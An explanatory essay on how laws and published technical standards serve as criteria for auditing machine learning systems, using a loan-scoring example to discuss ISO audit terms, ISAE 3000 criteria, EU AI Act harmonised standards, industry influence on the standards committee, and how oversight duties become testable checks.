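# Legal compliance and technical standards as criteria for auditing machine learning systems

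## What is an audit criterion, and how can a law or a standard supply one?

Machine learning software works out patterns from data, while older programs follow rules that a programmer wrote. Banks use it to score loan applications, employers to sort job candidates, and online platforms to choose what each user sees. An audit of a machine learning system compares evidence about the system, or about the organisation that runs it, with requirements fixed before the audit starts. Those requirements are the audit criteria. They can come from a company's own policies, a contract, the law or published technical standards. Outsiders can obtain laws and published standards, and the company under audit could not have written them alone.

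### From criterion to opinion

Most audit vocabulary is older than AI and comes from the auditing of quality management and company accounts. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft by the European standards bodies for companies that supply AI systems under the EU's AI Act, reproduces the definition that management-system auditors use. An audit is a "systematic and independent process for obtaining evidence and evaluating it objectively" to determine how far the auditee meets the criteria. For the meaning of "criteria", *prEN 18286* cites *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the general auditing handbook of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which defines them as the requirements with which an auditor compares evidence. Evidence is any record, statement of fact or other information that is relevant to the criteria and verifiable. A finding is the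 result of comparing the evidence with the criteria, and the conclusion, which accountants often call an opinion, is the overall result after the auditor has considered every finding.

Suppose a lender uses a model to score loan applications, and a law requires it to log the date, the score and the model version for every automated decision and to keep the log for a year. The audit criterion, taken almost word for word from that duty, is that every decision from the past twelve months has a log entry with those three items.

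The lender made 48,000 decisions in that time. The auditor takes her list of decisions from the system that mails the answers to applicants, because she could not find unlogged decisions by sampling the log itself. Her evidence consists of 200 randomly drawn decisions that she looks up in the log, an interview with the engineer in charge, and a test application that she watches go through. Of the 200 entries, 194 are complete. The other six lack the model version, and all six date from the same eleven days in March, after a model update renamed a field that the logging code relied on. She searches those days and finds about 1,450 incomplete entries. Her finding is non-compliance for the eleven days. Her opinion is that the lender met the logging duty during the year, except for eleven days in March when it failed to record the model version.

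The opinion covers only the log, which could be complete even if the model scored applicants badly. The opinion is also limited by sampling. Even if all 200 entries had been complete, the auditor could not have ruled out, at 95 per cent confidence, a failure rate of up to about 1.5 per cent, or some 700 decisions. ISO accepts this limit as normal in auditing, since auditors have finite time and resources, and ties the choice of sample to the confidence readers can place in the conclusion.

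Terms differ between professions. ISO uses "compliance" and "non-compliance" when the criteria are legal, and "conformity" and "nonconformity" otherwise. Internal auditors use "finding" only for problems. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Glossary Comparison* (2024) defines a finding as a gap between the criteria and the actual condition, so the 194 complete entries would produce no finding.

ISO defines a requirement as a need or expectation that is "stated, generally implied or obligatory", so custom can supply a criterion. The draft standard prEN 18286 drops implied requirements and keeps only those that are "stated and obligatory". It also redefines quality as the fulfilment of regulatory requirements, leaving out the customer expectations that ordinary quality standards include. An auditor using these definitions has to point to a text, and cannot fault a lender for falling short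 of what a decent lender would do.

It must also be possible to determine from evidence whether the requirement in the text has been met. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) calls an independent audit of this kind a "criterion audit" and describes criteria as verifiable or observable conditions that let an auditor reach an unambiguous opinion. The logging duty easily meets this description, but a duty to treat applicants fairly does not until somebody has decided what to measure.

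### Statutes, rules, standards and certificates

A statute is a law passed by a legislature, such as a national parliament, the lawmaking institutions of the European Union or, within narrower limits, a city council. It binds everyone in its scope, whether or not its drafters were thinking of software. *Auditing algorithms*, a discussion paper by the four UK regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), gives the example of a supermarket that uses facial recognition to judge whether a customer is old enough to buy alcohol. The supermarket would need to know that the system does not put it in breach of the Equality Act 2010. Legislators often specify the result and leave the technical means open. EU product law calls such a provision an essential requirement.

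A regulator's rule comes from a public agency that a legislature has authorized to supervise a field. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), for example, sets rules on governance and accountability for financial firms, and these still apply to a lender that automates its credit decisions. Regulators also publish guidance, such as the UK data protection regulator's guidance on AI. Guidance usually lacks the force of a rule, but it shows firms how the agency interprets the law, and an auditor can use it to make a criterion more specific where the statute is vague.

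A technical standard is a document of requirements or guidance that experts agree on through a recognised standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission or the engineers' association IEEE. Standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding, and following one is not in itself a legal defence. BSI's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the British edition of ISO's handbook, carries a notice that compliance with a British Standard "cannot confer immunity from legal obligations". EU law gives more weight to harmonised standards, which are written at the European Commission's request and cited in the EU's Official Journal. A company that meets one is presumed to conform with the legal requirements that the standard covers. In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026)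 announced the publication of the finished version of the draft quoted above. That standard acquired harmonised status on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

Only some standards can serve as criteria for auditing a system. The DRCF distinguishes standards for building algorithms (for instance, that training data should represent the population), standards for the performance of their outputs, and standards for conducting audits. ISO's handbook, which is of the last kind, would help the loan auditor plan her work and handle evidence, but it contains no requirement against which she could judge a loan-scoring model.

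A certificate, issued at the end of the process, is a certification body's statement that a product, process, organisation or person met named requirements when the body examined them. An accreditation body checks that certifiers are competent and impartial. In the UK, this is the national accreditation service, UKAS. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) noted that certificates of competence in AI assurance existed but that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued them. The DRCF adds that a certificate does not guarantee legal compliance unless a regulator has agreed to trust the certifier's verdict.

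Laws and standards also depend on each other. DRCF's *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024) reports that firms selling AI assurance told the regulators that standards can turn an audit into a checkbox exercise unless enforceable law backs them, and that enforcers have no baseline without standards.

### Who audits, and for whom

ISO sorts audits by the auditor's relation to the organisation. In a first-party or internal audit, the organisation checks itself. In a second-party audit, a customer or another interested party checks it, as when the lender audits the software company that sold it the scoring model. In a third-party audit, an independent body such as a certifier or a public authority conducts the audit. A consultant who audits on the organisation's behalf is still conducting an internal audit, so hiring an outsider does not by itself make an audit independent. Lam and colleagues call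 an auditor independent if she has no contract with the auditee, or if the auditee pays her fee but strict safeguards against conflicts of interest are in place.

Independence matters because other people will rely on the report. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Engagements other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2022), the Malaysian edition of the international standard ISAE 3000, describes an assurance engagement as work that leads to a conclusion meant to raise the confidence of users other than the party responsible for the subject. Consulting falls outside this definition. A consultant may study the same log as an auditor and recommend improvements to it, but she doesn't give outsiders a statement they can rely on.

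Assurance comes at two levels. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then states directly that the lender complied. For limited assurance, she does less work, accepts a higher risk, and gives a weaker conclusion, such as "nothing has come to our attention to suggest that the lender did not comply".

In 2022 the DRCF applied this distinction to algorithms and concluded that "an audit without commonly agreed standards cannot provide assurance, only advice". In interviews with 14 experts and two workshops, the regulators heard that auditors could enter the market with no check on their quality, and that existing standards were often vague, with very few turned into anything testable. These are opinions about a young market, but the conclusion rests on what assurance means. If two auditors choose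 different criteria, a reader cannot tell how much to rely on either verdict.

The sentence is somewhat stricter than the accountants' own rule. Lam and colleagues report that ISAE 3000 requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, but not generally agreed. An auditor could give assurance against a well-made criterion that only she and her client use. But outsiders would have to judge the criterion before they could use the opinion, and few can. The gap the regulators described has also been slow to close. The UK government wrote in September 2025 that it was still unclear which standards AI systems and their assurers should meet. In June 2026 the trade body techUK, in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, could not point to an agreed competency framework for the field or a professional body to uphold standards.

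### Investigations and impact assessments

The DRCF uses "audit" for almost any assessment of an algorithm and sorts audits by what the examiner looks at. A governance audit reviews policies and documents. An empirical audit measures a system's inputs and outputs. A technical audit examines the data, the code and the method. An empirical audit can reveal a bad outcome but generally cannot explain its cause. A technical audit might explain it, but requires access that companies are often reluctant to give.

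The DRCF uses the term "audit" broadly enough to include work that starts from suspected harm. The news organisation ProPublica compared the reoffending rates that a risk-scoring tool called COMPAS had predicted with actual reoffending over the next two years, and reported racial bias. Australia's competition regulator inspected the ranking algorithm of the hotel site Trivago and found that it favoured hotels that paid higher commissions over those with the cheapest rates. Lam and colleagues would not call work like ProPublica's an audit, because the examiners had no formal access to the system. They note that journalists tend to call such work an analysis or investigation.

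An auditor has her criteria before she sees the evidence, while an investigator may discover a harm first and then look for a rule against it. The investigator can therefore catch problems that no rule-maker foresaw. But if she reports no problems, that is little evidence that none exist, because she did not set out to check a defined list.

An impact assessment covers whom a system could affect in the future and how. Its output is open-ended. Lam and colleagues describe it as a prioritised list of risks or impacts with reasons for the ranking. An audit has to end in a determination, such as pass or fail, on which others can act. When a law makes an impact assessment compulsory, an auditor can determine whether an organisation met that requirement. UK data protection law, for example, requires an organisation to send an impact assessment to the regulator before it starts any processing that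 carries a high risk it cannot reduce. The auditor can check whether the organisation did so without having to judge the size of the risk herself.

### Why machine learning is awkward to audit

Unlike ordinary software, a machine learning model has no written rule for an auditor to read, and its designers describe its behaviour in statistics. The DRCF points out that the only way to know every output would be to test every possible input, which nobody can do for a system in real use.

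The statistics also depend on who the model is applied to. Suppose the loan model misjudges 4 per cent of applicants in one group and 14 per cent in another. If the first group makes up 90 per cent of applicants and the second 10 per cent, the overall error rate is 5 per cent. If the lender opens branches elsewhere and the split becomes even, the rate rises to 9 per cent, although the model has not changed. The DRCF therefore holds that a certificate applies only to the use that the auditor examined.

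Developers update their models, in some cases every week or every day, because performance decays as conditions change. After retraining, earlier test results may no longer hold, and the model may have new biases. Some models retrain on each user's device, so two customers end up with systems that behave differently. Others respond to the behaviour of people or other algorithms, which a test in isolation cannot reproduce. Banks have long audited their statistical models, but the DRCF found that their methods assume a model does not change after release.

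A lender may buy its model from one company, which trained it on data from another. The developer usually knows more about the model than the lender does, and the lender knows more than its regulator. Assurance firms told the DRCF in 2024 that they had particular trouble getting access to systems their clients had bought from third-party developers. Some had resorted to having access rights written into procurement contracts.

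### What accountability adds to inspection

A long supply chain also makes it hard to say who should answer for a failure. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, call this the problem of "many hands" and use the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability. Under that definition, an actor is accountable when it has an enforceable obligation to explain and justify itself to a forum, which can question it, pass judgement and possibly impose sanctions. The forum might be a regulator, a court, an oversight committee or, in some settings, a journalist. Cooper and colleagues conclude that any such arrangement must settle who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances.

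Inspection alone settles none of these. The loan auditor can establish that the log was defective in March, but her report may still go unpublished or lead to no action. Lam and colleagues note that most algorithm audits never reach the public, often because of confidentiality agreements with clients. The DRCF heard that action after an audit is sometimes insufficient, particularly because the people affected have no means of redress.

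A legal criterion can supply some of the missing parts, because a statute usually names the party that owes the duty and the authority that enforces it. Under the FCA's regime, an individual senior manager remains accountable for the outcomes of the business activity they oversee, whatever technology the firm uses there, so the lender could not blame the March gap on the software. A voluntary standard has no means of enforcement of its own. It gives a forum something definite to hold the lender to, but someone else has to provide the forum.

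## What justifies using laws and standards as the criteria?

A company that fails an audit may lose a contract, a certificate or the right to sell a product. If it passes, people who never see the system will rely on the result. The case for judging the company against law and published standards starts from these consequences and has four premises:

1. The company must be able to know the criteria before the audit. Otherwise it cannot prepare, and the auditor may penalise it for breaking a rule that did not exist when it built the system.
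2. Other people must be able to inspect the criteria. A rejected loan applicant cannot tell what a pass is worth unless she can see what the lender passed.
3. The verdict must not depend on the auditor's taste. Two competent auditors with the same evidence should reach much the same conclusion.
4. Laws and published standards meet these conditions better than ethical principles or a company's own policy.

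An auditor whose verdict has consequences should therefore take her criteria from law or published standards where they exist. This argument does not apply to an investigator looking for unknown problems, since nobody loses a certificate because of her findings.

Laws and standards are fairly easy to defend as audit criteria when compared with ethical principles. Suppose the principle is that AI should be fair. A loan model approves 60 per cent of applicants from one group and 45 per cent from another, but it treats applicants with the same predicted risk alike. One auditor might fail the model because the approval rates differ, while another might pass it because applicants with equal risk are treated equally. Both would be applying the principle, so the result would depend on which auditor the lender hired.

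The case for using laws and standards rather than a developer's own policy depends on the premise that the audited party must not control the criteria. Company policy can otherwise have the same merits as law. The developer knows its policy in advance, can publish it, and can make it exact enough to leave little to judgment, for instance by promising that error rates for any two groups will differ by no more than two percentage points. But the developer can also change two points to five the week before the audit. Statutes satisfy the premise fairly well, although companies lobby legislators. Standards satisfy it less clearly, because companies send their own employees to the committees that write them.

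### The five marks of suitable criteria

Accountants have a more detailed test. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, forbids an auditor to accept an engagement unless the criteria have five characteristics. The left-hand column below lists them, closely following a summary by Ciferi, a vendor that publishes guides for auditors. The other columns apply them to four kinds of text that the loan auditor might use to judge whether the lender's model is biased.

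| Mark | Statute | Technical standard | Ethical principles | Developer's own policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance: the conclusion helps readers decide | Good: readers need to know whether the lender broke the law | Varies with what the drafters set out to protect | Good: applicants care about fairness | Good for managers, poor for outsiders |
| Completeness: no relevant factor is missing | Fails where legislators did not act | Fails outside the standard's scope | Good: "fairness" covers every kind of bias | Fails where the developer left out a weak spot |
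| Reliability: evaluations are reasonably consistent | Poor for words such as "appropriate" | Good if it sets a repeatable test | Fails | Good if it sets a figure |
| Neutrality: the conclusion is free from bias | Fairly good: legislators vote in public | Disputed | Varies: some companies write their own lists | Fails |
| Understandability: readers take the same meaning from the text | Fair: courts settle disputed words | Good for specialists | Poor: easy to read in several ways | Varies |

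A statute is most likely to fail on reliability. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include most systems for scoring individuals' credit, to manage their data in ways "appropriate" to the system's purpose. Article 9 requires that the risk remaining after mitigation be acceptable. Neither article sets a numerical threshold. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, conclude that the Act in effect outsources hard normative questions, including how to assess bias, to bodies whose expertise is mainly technical. Article 10 alone gives the loan auditor little more guidance than the principle of fairness does. Its one advantage is that a court can eventually decide what "appropriate" means, and later auditors can follow that decision.

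A standard can supply precision that the law lacks. The European Commission reviews harmonised standards for the AI Act against a checklist that it agreed with the standards bodies. The wording of a standard must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests must be reproducible and show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. These requirements are close to what accountants mean by reliability.

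But a precise standard may address the wrong thing. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, failed the Commission's review on relevance. The Commission found that its concept of risk differs fundamentally from the AI Act's. The standard covers risk to the organisation, while the Act covers risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A lender could meet the standard by managing its own exposure to lawsuits and bad publicity very well, while its model kept rejecting good applicants from one group.

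Ciferi's *What are criteria (in assurance)?* says that completeness is the characteristic practitioners most often miss, because criteria can look well defined and still omit something material. A developer's policy is especially prone to this. If the developer holds data on applicants' sex but not their ethnicity, it may write an exact rule about sex and nothing about ethnicity, and the rule's exactness makes the gap harder to notice. Broad principles have the opposite problem. They leave out little because the people who wrote them did not have to say how to test them.

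No candidate has all five marks. A statute combined with a standard comes closest, since the statute establishes what matters and the standard can specify how to measure it. Under ISAE 3000, auditors may also presume that established criteria are suitable, but not criteria that a company develops for itself. Established criteria include laws and regulations, as well as documents from recognised expert bodies that follow a transparent due process, so the presumption for a technical standard depends on how the experts wrote it.

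### When the law is late, local or silent

Laws and standards can serve as audit criteria even though software changes faster than legislators act. Old laws apply to new tools, as the UK's Equality Act does to a supermarket's facial recognition. Davis and Schmidt add that the standards bodies that fill in the details can adapt faster than legislators.

Experience with the AI Act only partly supports the claim that standards are faster than legislation. The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, over a year before the Act entered into force, but the drafters still missed their August 2025 deadline. Late that year, the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems until standards and other support tools were in place, as ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported.

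Laws also differ between countries. One country might require a lender to record applicants' ethnicity to test for bias while another forbids keeping such data, so no single practice could pass an audit in both. An international standard would give auditors one text, but its drafters have to find wording that countries with different ideas of fairness can all accept. According to Davis and Schmidt, the international specification on unwanted bias that the European bodies have adopted avoids directly addressing what bias is and how to correct it. They expect European drafters to have a somewhat easier task, because EU fundamental rights law already answers some of the normative questions.

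The hardest case for the argument is a harm that no law covers. A lending app might learn which customers are likely to borrow more than is good for them and send those customers more offers. If that is legal and no standard mentions it, the auditor has no violation to report. She and her client, or a regulator, could write an extra criterion and publish it before the audit. The company would then have notice and outsiders could inspect the text, though nobody could presume that the criterion was suitable. She should not fail the company on her own view of good lending, because no legislature gave her that power. The drawback of this restraint is that readers may take a clean verdict to cover harms the auditor never looked for, and a company may exploit that mistake, a practice critics call audit-washing.

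### Who writes the standards

CEN and CENELEC drew up their AI standards in a joint committee, JTC 21, whose membership they do not publish. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks corporate lobbying, tried to reconstruct the membership from LinkedIn profiles, posts and conference biographies. Its *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143 people. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55 per cent of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9 per cent) from civil society. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the list. More than half of the corporate members represented European companies, and nearly a quarter American ones.

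The count is incomplete, as the group acknowledges. The Commission put the registered membership at more than 200, so the sample covers at most about 70 per cent of it. Consultants who sell advice on standards may be more likely than other members to mention the committee online, because they have a commercial reason to advertise their seat, though the group saw no reason to suspect differences of this kind.

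Headcounts are also a poor guide to who decides, because national standards bodies vote on the drafts after agreeing a position in their own committees. Industry made up more than half of the French, British and Dutch committees, and only two of the 89 British members came from civil society. A company with offices in several countries can join several of these bodies, whereas the European organisations that the EU funds to represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment have no vote. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Camille Dornier, who had followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, described a milder case in which an expert representing one country defended a comment by a colleague from the same company who represented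 another country.

In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission acknowledged that industry was still the majority and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. It added that far more civil society experts took part than in standards for other product safety laws. Companies know how their systems work and will have to apply the standards, so a committee without them might write tests that nobody can run.

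A year later the Commission told the European Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts, citing a survey that the committee's inclusiveness group had begun in March 2025. The two counts differ less than they seem to, because by Corporate Europe Observatory's figures 65 of 143 people, about 45 per cent, were outside companies and consultancies, and some of the survey's independents may be self-employed consultants. The Commission gave no response rate, and the survey results are on a platform that requires a login.

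The Commission had better evidence on who holds which posts. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, chairs the working group drafting the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the inclusiveness group, and the consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group. EU grants for all their standards work, not only on AI, average €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for ETUC. The Commission conceded that such organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

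The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 is the best-documented test of whether the number of industry representatives on standards committees biases the text. An expert who sat on both the European and the international committee described a "big push" from large American technology companies to adopt it as the AI Act's quality management standard, which would have left companies that already followed it with little to change. The European committee instead agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where European law required, and the Commission ruled the original unsuitable. But the argument delayed work on the quality management standard by more than a year, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, and some of its interviewees suspected that delay was the aim.

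The Commission's appeal to expertise is convincing for a question such as how to measure the difference between two groups' error rates. It is much less convincing for how large a difference the law should tolerate, because engineers have no special knowledge of that. Galvagna (2023), in *Inclusive AI governance*, had already argued that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. According to Davis and Schmidt, a committee can therefore either decide such questions itself, arguably without the authority to do so, or seek a consensus that may not exist.

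Karen Yeung, a law professor, and Patricia Shaw, a consultant, have both taken part in writing the AI standards. They think the present process works well for making products compatible and for basic health and safety. For politically contested questions, they propose that the Commission lead the drafting through "common specifications", which the AI Act allows, as the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* reports. The Commission told the Ombudsman in early 2026 that it did not plan to use them, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. The proposal would put a public authority in charge of contested choices, though the Commission would still need industry's technical knowledge to write workable tests.

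### Who can read them

ISAE 3000 requires criteria to be both suitable and available to the people who will use the auditor's report. Anyone can read a statute free of charge. National standards bodies usually charge for standards, and a rejected loan applicant is unlikely to buy one to find out which requirements her lender met. Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have changed the position for harmonised standards.

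In *James Elliott Construction* (case C-613/14, 2016), a dispute between an Irish builder and its supplier of crushed stone, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, although a private body writes it and companies are free not to follow it. The Court reached this view partly because the standard is under public control. The European Commission must keep the drafting under "detailed monitoring" and confirm that the final text complies with the law before the standard is cited in the Official Journal.

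In *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P, 2024), two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. The Court ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure, because the standards were part of the law and the rule of law requires free access to it.

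The Commission reads the ruling narrowly. It argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, and that the public therefore has no equivalent right to drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. When the Commission wrote this in February 2026, the Journal had cited no standard for the AI Act. The quality management standard EN 18286 has since gained harmonised status, so even on this narrow reading the Commission must now disclose it on request. The ruling does not give access to standards without that status, such as ISO/IEC 42001.

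The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of April 2026, notes that the Court took no position on whether the public interest might also extend to the drafting papers (agendas, minutes and lists of participants). A reader can therefore learn what a cited standard requires but may be unable to find out who argued for a particular threshold.

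### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory had raised that problem in July 2025 with the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents, make consultants name their clients, and improve the balance of interests. It based these demands on the rules for the Commission's own expert groups.

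The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter that opened the inquiry that September, quoted the Commission's earlier statement that it "is not responsible for the content" that standards bodies produce. Anjinho, the Ombudsman, found this difficult to reconcile with the case law.

The Commission replied that the quotation was incomplete, and it accepted responsibility for monitoring the process and checking the result. Seven of its officials were registered observers in the committee. In February 2025, about a dozen officials had reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of detail, the scope and how the standards fitted together. Member states and the European Parliament can also object to a standard once the Official Journal has cited it. The Commission still held that it could not interfere in a standard's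 technical content so long as the standard met the legal requirements.

The Commission defended the standards bodies against criticism of their secrecy. It said that minutes and membership lists exist, that anyone may apply to join a national body and so gain access to them, and that any interested party can comment on a finished draft during a public enquiry. It also argued that the rules for expert groups would not work because members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which no company that supplies AI systems could do. This is a good reason not to copy the conflict rule, but it doesn't apply to the narrower request to publish experts' employers, which would exclude nobody. Against that request, the Commission cited data protection, copyright and the possible effect on the standards bodies' business model.

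It also disclosed that the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The code of conduct forbids participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information that isn't in the official minutes. Commission officials could watch the meetings, but they had no list of the speakers' employers.

Anjinho closed the case (1974/2025/MIK) on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) gives three grounds: the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and it was working to involve more of civil society. But she stressed that procedures for measures so central to EU legislation should be transparent. She encouraged the Commission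 to use the means it had to make the standards bodies more open, and suggested ways to do so. Her office announced the outcome as *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The decision clears the Commission's conduct. CEN and CENELEC are private bodies, and the inquiry did not examine whether the text of any standard favours industry. An auditor who uses a harmonised AI standard therefore depends mainly on the Commission's review of the finished text, because she cannot see how the committee arrived at it. If no public authority has reviewed a standard, she lacks even that check. Where a statute covers the same subject, she can keep the statute as the criterion and take only the test from the standard. If the test later proves too lenient, she can still find that the lender broke the law.

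## How is a legal duty turned into something an auditor can check?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers (companies that develop AI systems and supply or use them under their own name) to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able, among other things, to disregard, override or reverse the system's output. The duty will apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027, according to *MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how regulators and companies can learn from applying the Act.

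Effective oversight, like fairness, needs a definition that an auditor can test. The table shows how this duty is audited at a lender that counts as a provider because it built its own scoring model.

| Link | In the loan audit | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Provision | People must be able to override the system's output | Legislators |
| Interpretation | They must be able to do so before a refusal reaches the applicant | Lawyers and regulators, eventually courts |
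| Criterion | A loan officer can override any refusal before the lender sends it | Auditor, regulator or standards committee |
| Sub-criteria | The override works, officers need no manager's approval, and they have at least five minutes per file | The same people, with advice from engineers |
| Evidence | Staff rules, access settings, and the times at which each refusal opened for review and went out | The lender supplies it, the auditor selects from it |
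| Test | The auditor overrides 20 test refusals and checks the timing of 200 real ones | Auditor |
| Decision rule | Staff rules require no approval, all 20 overrides take effect, and at least 190 of the 200 refusals stayed open for five minutes | Auditor, before she sees the results |
| Finding | The rules and overrides pass, but only 150 refusals stayed open long enough, so the lender fails the criterion | Nobody, if the rule is clear |
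| Opinion | The lender did not give its officers enough time to override refusals | Auditor, who judges how serious the failure is |

The result of this audit depends on the five-minute limit, which the auditor chose and the Act does not mention. If the auditor had chosen one minute, and 196 of the refusals had stayed open that long, the lender would have passed on the same evidence.

The interpretation matters even more. A lawyer could argue that an officer who reverses a refusal on appeal, after the applicant has heard, has also overridden it. The criterion would then need no time limit. Until a regulator or court settles the point, the auditor should record which reading she chose, so that anyone who disagrees with her verdict can identify the point of disagreement.

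*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) measured how far legally trained people differ when they judge compliance directly against an article of the Act. A language model wrote 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems. Six people with legal training (law students, law graduates and lawyers) rated the excerpts, three to an excerpt, from 1 (very probably not compliant) to 5 (very probably compliant). Their agreement was 0.651, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. One credit-scoring excerpt received a 1 and two 5s for compliance with the article on risk management.

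Much of the disagreement came from two raters, one unusually strict and one unusually lenient. Without them, agreement rose to 0.786. The raters differed most over Article 10, on data, and Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, both of which rely heavily on the word "appropriate". Agreeing on sub-criteria should narrow these differences, though the study did not test this.

Breaking a legal duty into sub-criteria can also narrow it. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), by Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, divides the Act's duties into smaller requirements and lists ways to verify each, drawn from ISO standards, audit manuals and research papers. It sorts these methods into controls, such as rules, records and safeguards, and tests that measure how a system behaves. Five of the seven methods for robustness and accuracy are tests, while all seven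 for human oversight are controls, such as confirming that an operator can take over and that tampering would show in the logs.

An auditor who used only that list could confirm that the loan officers have an override button without learning whether they ever notice a wrong refusal. To find out, she could plant 30 wrong refusals among the ordinary files and count how many the officers catch. The researchers do not claim that their list is exhaustive, and they expect others to break the duties down differently.

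### The criterion audit

Lam and colleagues offer the most detailed procedure for this kind of work. In their criterion audit, an auditor judges an algorithmic system against a "normative framework", such as a law or a standard. The system must meet every criterion to pass.

They highlight four features. First, the criteria are standardised and public. Second, the audit aims only to measure compliance with the chosen framework or give assurance about it. Third, the auditors have standardised training and accreditation, and follow a professional code. Fourth, the results are at least partly public, although the company can withhold security details and trade secrets. The third feature was largely an aspiration in 2024, when most AI auditors learned on the job.

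An auditor can work in two ways. In a direct assessment she tests the model herself, or interviews the people it affects. In an indirect verification the company does the testing and she judges whether it did so properly. Lam and colleagues allow both, and mixtures of the two, but they built their procedure around verification. It has five steps:

1. **Scoping.** The auditor learns what the system does and where it sits in the company's work, through a questionnaire or interviews.
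2. **Submission.** The company sends documents for each criterion. She forms a first view and asks for more documents or interviews where she needs them.
3. **Verification.** She checks that the evidence is true, for instance by reading communication logs or watching an engineer rerun a calculation, and then reaches her final view.
4. **Publication.** Her report gives the result for each criterion, the overall outcome and her opinion. The company may read it first, but only to point out factual errors and serious omissions.
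5. **Certification.** The system receives a certificate that states the outcome.

Verification is cheaper for companies that already have internal audit teams. Lam and colleagues also argue that verification makes the auditor more independent, because someone who designed and ran a test lacks the distance to judge its rigor. They concede that direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping.

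All six of them worked for BABL AI, a for-profit company that had used the framework for paid audits since 2022, and they disclose that wider use of audits is in their business interest. A method that requires less testing per client also lets an audit firm take on more clients. The argument about distance therefore deserves scrutiny, and it is only half convincing. People are poor judges of their own tests, but under verification the company designs the test, and it has more to gain than the auditor from a lenient one. If the lender leaves its three worst months out of the data, the auditor can watch a correct calculation and still miss the problem. It seems safer for her to review the lender's tests and repeat the most important ones on data that she selects.

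Under the framework, an auditor can also write criteria that go beyond the law. For New York City's hiring law, which at a minimum requires a statistical comparison between groups, Lam and colleagues added criteria on governance and risk assessment, which they consider necessary for judging whether the statistics are reliable. A company that failed only the added criteria might still have obeyed the law, so the auditor should report those results separately from the results on the legal requirements.

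Financial auditors end an audit with one of four kinds of opinion, each with a settled meaning. AI auditors have no widely adopted equivalent, so a "pass" from one firm may not mean the same as one from another.

### Documents, procedures, numbers and open terms

Duties to produce a document are the easiest to turn into checks because the auditor has to add the least. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation, and an annex lists what it must contain. The auditor can use the annex as a checklist, and two auditors with the same file should reach the same results. A complete file may still contain false statements, so the auditor also has to compare some of its statements with the system.

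Duties to follow a procedure require more evidence. For the risk management system required under Article 9, the auditor needs to see that the procedure exists, that staff followed it, and that it starts when it should. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, give an example of a procedure that doesn't start when it should. A company runs a chatbot that advises on creditworthiness and looks up its answers in a collection of documents. Three weeks after assessing the system, the company updates the collection, and the share of made-up answers rises from 4 to 9 per cent. Nobody reassesses the risk, because under the company's procedure only a "substantial modification" triggers a new assessment, and the model itself has not changed. An auditor who checked only that the company followed its procedure would pass the company. Paul and Nandy would have any change to the documents trigger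 a new assessment.

Some duties set a numerical limit. Providers must keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, so the auditor compares the age of the oldest logs with that minimum. The limit provides a pass/fail rule, but somebody still has to interpret which events belong in the log.

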